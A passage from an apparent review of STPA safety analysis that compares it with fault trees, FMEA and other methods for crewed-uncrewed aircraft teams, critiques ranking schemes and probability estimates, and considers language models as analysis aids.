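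A reviewer who finds an isolated gap has reason to send the analysis back. If the analysis omits changes of role or uses an out-of-date control structure, the reviewer is justified in rejecting it, because the analysts will have to repeat step 3 for every action that the error affects.

### Comparisons with fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Even a sound analysis may be a poor use of time if a quicker method would have produced the same findings. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on a different system each time, so no method was always used by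 the best group or on the easiest system. The students had two hours of training before each two-hour task, and each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the different kinds of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

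STPA's lead in the first row and the extra time it took were both statistically significant. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, although they had little experience with safety analysis.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of the correct answers that someone finds. Here nobody knew the correct answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or they counted a requirement twice when two groups found it. The experiment therefore shows that students wrote down more requirements with STPA, but not whether those included everything from the other two lists or were more important.

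Some of STPA's lead came from working longer. Per hour, the students produced about 23% of the total with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. The figures for each method also rest on only three lists, because each group handed in one joint list per task.

Later comparisons mostly favour STPA. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* cites five, published between 2018 and 2023, as showing that STPA found all the causes that older methods found, as well as others in software and system design. The older methods included HAZOP, in which analysts use guide words such as "more" or "late" to look for deviations. One of the five comparisons has the same lead author as the air-taxi study.

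But the same paper cites a 2019 comparison on a car's forward collision avoidance system, in which analysts found more software errors with STPA and more component failures with FMEA. This is difficult to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim that in every comparison, STPA has found everything the older methods found. A team that has the resources for both would do well to use FMEA for the radios and actuators, and STPA for the interactions between controllers.

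In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other systems-based methods. They measured whether analysts found the same risks when they repeated an analysis, and how well their results matched a reference. STPA yielded the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods. Even a long list of risks can therefore change when the same analyst repeats the analysis, with some entries dropped and others added.

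### What a count proves, and what the work costs

Chen and colleagues merged the duplicates among the air-taxi study's 432 requirements, which left 202. Each duplicate records another cause that the same requirement addresses, so the repetition is not a fault. But it makes the total a poor basis for comparing methods, because analysts who merged duplicates as they went along would have reported fewer than half as many requirements from the same findings.

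An analysis is better judged by how many distinct findings changed the design or the procedures than by how many situations the analysts wrote down. By that measure, the 28 extra precautions in Montes's flight-test plan matter more than its 392 unsafe control actions. The additional causes that Kopeikin found with STPA-Teaming need to be judged the same way.

Hours are easier to count, though the 54 hours of modelling in Pennington's study exclude the time designers spend on the results. A reviewer can use the time an analysis takes to calculate a break-even probability. Suppose eight people work for 11 days, the combined length of the three XQ-58A sessions, for a total of 88 person-days. If a late redesign of the takeover software would take 2,000 person-days, the analysis is worth doing if it has at least a 4.4% chance of preventing that redesign (88 ÷ 2,000), without counting any lives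 or aircraft saved. The redesign figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the designers can still change the software.

### When analysts disagree

Critics object that the results depend on who does the analysis, and the air-taxi analysts agree that this is a significant limitation. Fault trees and FMEA also depend on an analyst to think of the failures, so this is no reason to prefer them, and it is more useful to ask how to reduce the dependence.

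One remedy is to combine several people's analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied a related method, Net-HARMS. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts also reviewed the "false alarms", risks that participants had named but the reference analysis lacked, and concluded that these might be credible. If so, the reference was incomplete, and scores based on such a reference may understate how well the analysts did.

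Analysts who work separately before pooling their results can also estimate how many scenarios they all missed, using the capture-recapture method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and another finds 50, with 25 in common. The first team found half of the second team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is about 80. The teams found 65 between them, so about 15 are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

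A shared template is an easier remedy. The air-taxi analysts used a list of common causes, arranged by the type of unsafe action and by whether the controller was a person or a machine. They report that it saved effort and reduced the differences between analysts. However, everyone who uses the list may miss a cause that is not on it.

### Ranking hundreds of results

An analysis with hundreds of entries can bury the ones that matter. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, describe the scheme that picked out the 110 high-priority unsafe actions in the air-taxi study. It combines three scores:

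- Severity runs from 1, for a slightly degraded mission, to 20, for the death of everyone involved.
- The controller's weight depends on its place in the control structure, from 6 for the regulator at the top to 1 for the pilot.
- Experts judge how disruptive, critical and hard to detect the action is, how far it affects others, and whether existing rules already deal with it.

The analysts multiply severity by weight and plot the product against the experts' score on a coloured grid. Three of the published examples show how much the weight matters:

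| Unsafe action | Severity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot requests a landing too late, while descending in poor visibility towards a busy aerodrome | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| The regulator approves a scheduled flight some weeks late | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| The regulator certifies an aircraft too late for its scheduled flight, with no other aircraft available | 12 | 6 | 72 |

On this axis, the two paperwork delays rank above a pilot's mistake that could kill everyone aboard. The experts put the mistake well above both delays, so the grid partly corrects the problem. El Badaoui and colleagues defend the weights because one decision by a regulator can affect many flights, but they accept that a single weight per controller may misrepresent particular actions. The scheme would be hard to defend for a mixed team, because the harbour wingman's separation monitor would get the lowest weight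 even though its missed turn may be the last event before a collision. A better weight would reflect how much time anyone else has to correct the action.

One way to handle subjective scores is to vary each score at random by up to 10%, repeat this 1,000 times and average the resulting ranks. This shows which ranks are sensitive to small changes in the scores. It cannot make the scores objective, because the variation around a mistaken score is still centered on the mistake. The variation is also small compared with real disagreement between experts. Two experts ranked one pair of unsafe actions in opposite orders, and on a scale from 1 to 3, the difference between a 2 and a 3 is 50%.

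Chen and colleagues rank the requirements in a similar way. The kind of remedy counts for 40% of a requirement's score, and removing the cause scores highest while training or signs score lowest. A gap in existing regulations counts for 30%, and time and cost count for 15% each, with quick and cheap requirements scoring higher. They combine this score with the priority of the unsafe action. Chen and colleagues found that two requirements moved more than five places between simulation runs, and they treat this as a reason to look at the data again. Including cost is reasonable for deciding what to do first, but if the money runs out partway through the list, an expensive protection may be left undone.

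Ranking is also risky for teams because two actions can each look minor but be dangerous in combination. Analysts who drop low-ranked actions early may discard two that would together cause a collision, so they should search for unsafe combinations before they rank anything.

### Scenarios without probabilities

STPA doesn't assign probabilities to scenarios, which frustrates managers who have to compare risks. Defenders reply that nobody has a trustworthy failure rate for a misunderstanding between a pilot and a program, and that an invented number is worse than none. This is fair for most causes in a team analysis, but some parts of a scenario can be measured, such as how often a satellite link drops out.

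Analysts can get the wrong answer when they multiply probabilities together as if the events were independent. Suppose the harbour team's link is down 2% of the time, and the operator is steering wingman A 5% of the time. If the two were independent, the link would be down during manual steering for 0.1% of the flight (0.02 × 0.05). But the operator mostly takes over when something has gone wrong, and enemy jamming may cause both the takeover and the lost link. If the link is down for 30% of the time that the operator is steering, the two coincide for 1.5% of the flight, fifteen times the first estimate.

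Analysts can use STPA to find such a dependence before anyone does the arithmetic, then measure the combined event directly in trials. If they cannot measure it, managers still have to decide. Managers can consider how bad the outcome would be and what it would cost to prevent, and should record that their decision was a judgement.

### Hazards that appear after the design is finished

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, makes the more basic objection that analysts using STPA assume they can identify most hazardous situations at design time. Harel argues that this assumption fails when software learns, the context keeps changing and scattered controllers interpret the same situation differently. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so analysts cannot examine them all.

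One of Harel's examples is from Kandahar in 2001. A GPS unit reset after a battery change, and the stored waypoint changed from the position of a Taliban target to the unit's own position. The case illustrates well how two parties can act on different information, but it supports the objection only weakly, because the reset was a built-in behaviour and analysts who follow the STPA handbook would look for this kind of wrong belief after a restart. The objection is stronger for a team that gets a retrained planner every month, or flies with a partner's wingman that its analysts have never seen.

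Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its own permitted actions. During operation, the controllers would share a record of which scenario is active and check that they all agree. If they disagreed, the system would allow only conservative actions until they agreed again.

In the harbour team, "lead silent" would be one such scenario. If the pilot and both planners had switched to it together, planner A would not have mistaken silence for a fault. But controllers need a working link to compare records, and the plan cuts the lead's link near the harbour. A cautious fallback can also be dangerous, as the wingman's climb was in the invented collision. Analysts would therefore have to apply STPA to every fallback and to the checking mechanism.

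Harel acknowledges that the proposal depends on well-chosen scenarios, adds delay, does not deal with defective sensors or cyber-attacks, and still needs formal definition and testing. A more modest step is to monitor recorded assumptions in flight, such as the one about the harbour link's delay, and reopen the analysis when one fails.

### What other methods add for teams

Several methods start from how a team works rather than from a loss. In *Teaming with industrial cobots*, Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues applied three approaches to one collaborative robot, a mobile platform with a lifting arm. The platform drives itself between jobs, stays locked while the arm picks up a load, and follows the operator sideways as they drill a row of holes in concrete. By gripping both handles of the arm, the operator also helps determine how the platform moves.

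The researchers first drew a STAMP control structure, which showed the signal from the handles reaching the platform's mode controller. They then used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts describe work as linked functions and examine how ordinary variation in one spreads to the others. Their model, which had 23 functions, showed that guiding the arm by hand was both a physical movement and a command to the platform. The third method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), represents tasks, information and team members as networks. Managing the platform's mode had more outgoing links than any other task, so an error there could spread furthest.

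All three analyses found that an operator might take hold of the arm without realising that this affects how the platform behaves. Their agreement carries less weight because the same researchers did all three with invented data and left the later steps of STPA to another paper. The network results also probably contain a copying error, since one column ranks 0.236 below 0.028. Adriaensen and colleagues consider control structures better suited to early design, and the other two methods to systems already in use.

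In interdependence analysis, engineers ask what the members of a team need from one another. *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the reconnaissance mission mentioned earlier, in which a crewed aircraft launches an uncrewed one. For each task, from launching the drone to handing over the reconnaissance, the paper's tables list the sub-tasks, who performs them, the abilities required and two alternative ways to divide the work. The method is based on the idea that team members should be able to observe, predict and direct one another. These three properties overlap with the coordination elements in Kip Johnson's method, but the tables also cover routine help that an analyst starting from hazards would miss.

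*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a five-step framework for teams that include AI. Analysts draw the activities of person and machine side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, apply a general list of failure modes at those points, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure forwards and backwards. They use one set of prompts to consider whether people use the output as intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it, and another to consider the machine's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness.

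Larwood and colleagues' worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. If the recommendations are hard to understand in time, the controller may stop reading them or follow them blindly. If they keep changing, as the fleet operator's plans did, the controller has the same problem as that operator. Larwood and colleagues have not tested the framework on a real system, and they intend it to supplement established safety methods.

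Each of these methods would raise a different question about the harbour team:

| Method | Question for the harbour team |
|---|---|
| FRAM | What happens if the pilot's last pass and the operator's handback both run slightly late? |
| EAST | Which tasks lose information when the lead's position broadcast stops? |
| Interdependence analysis | Can the operator see enough of planner A's work to help before a takeover is necessary? |
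| Larwood and colleagues' framework | If a trained planner receives the same picture twice, does it choose the same route? |

An STPA team could ask all four questions, but the basic method doesn't prompt it to ask the first or the last. A reviewer who finds such a gap can request the matching method for only that part of the system.

### Language models as assistants

Language models look well suited to the repetitive parts of STPA. Harel, relying on engineering judgement rather than a trial, suggests using them to propose unsafe control actions, generate alternative scenarios, uncover hidden assumptions and cope with the number of combinations. Harel also warns that they can produce convincing but incorrect accounts, and would rely on formal models and verified constraints for the final decision.

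If analysts used a model to fill in the table of unsafe actions, a complete table would no longer show that anyone had thought about each cell, because a model can fill every cell in minutes. The reviewer would have to rely more on random samples and on asking the analysts which fact about the aircraft makes an entry true. Pooling results would also help less, because ten runs of the same model are likely to share blind spots that ten separate analysts would not.

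A fair trial would use a finished analysis that has never been published, since a model may have been trained on published ones. The experimenters would give the model only the control structure and the losses. People who know the aircraft would then judge the model's entries alongside those of human analysts, without knowing which were which. The experimenters should also record how long these experts need to weed out the plausible but wrong entries, because that work could cancel out the time the model saves.
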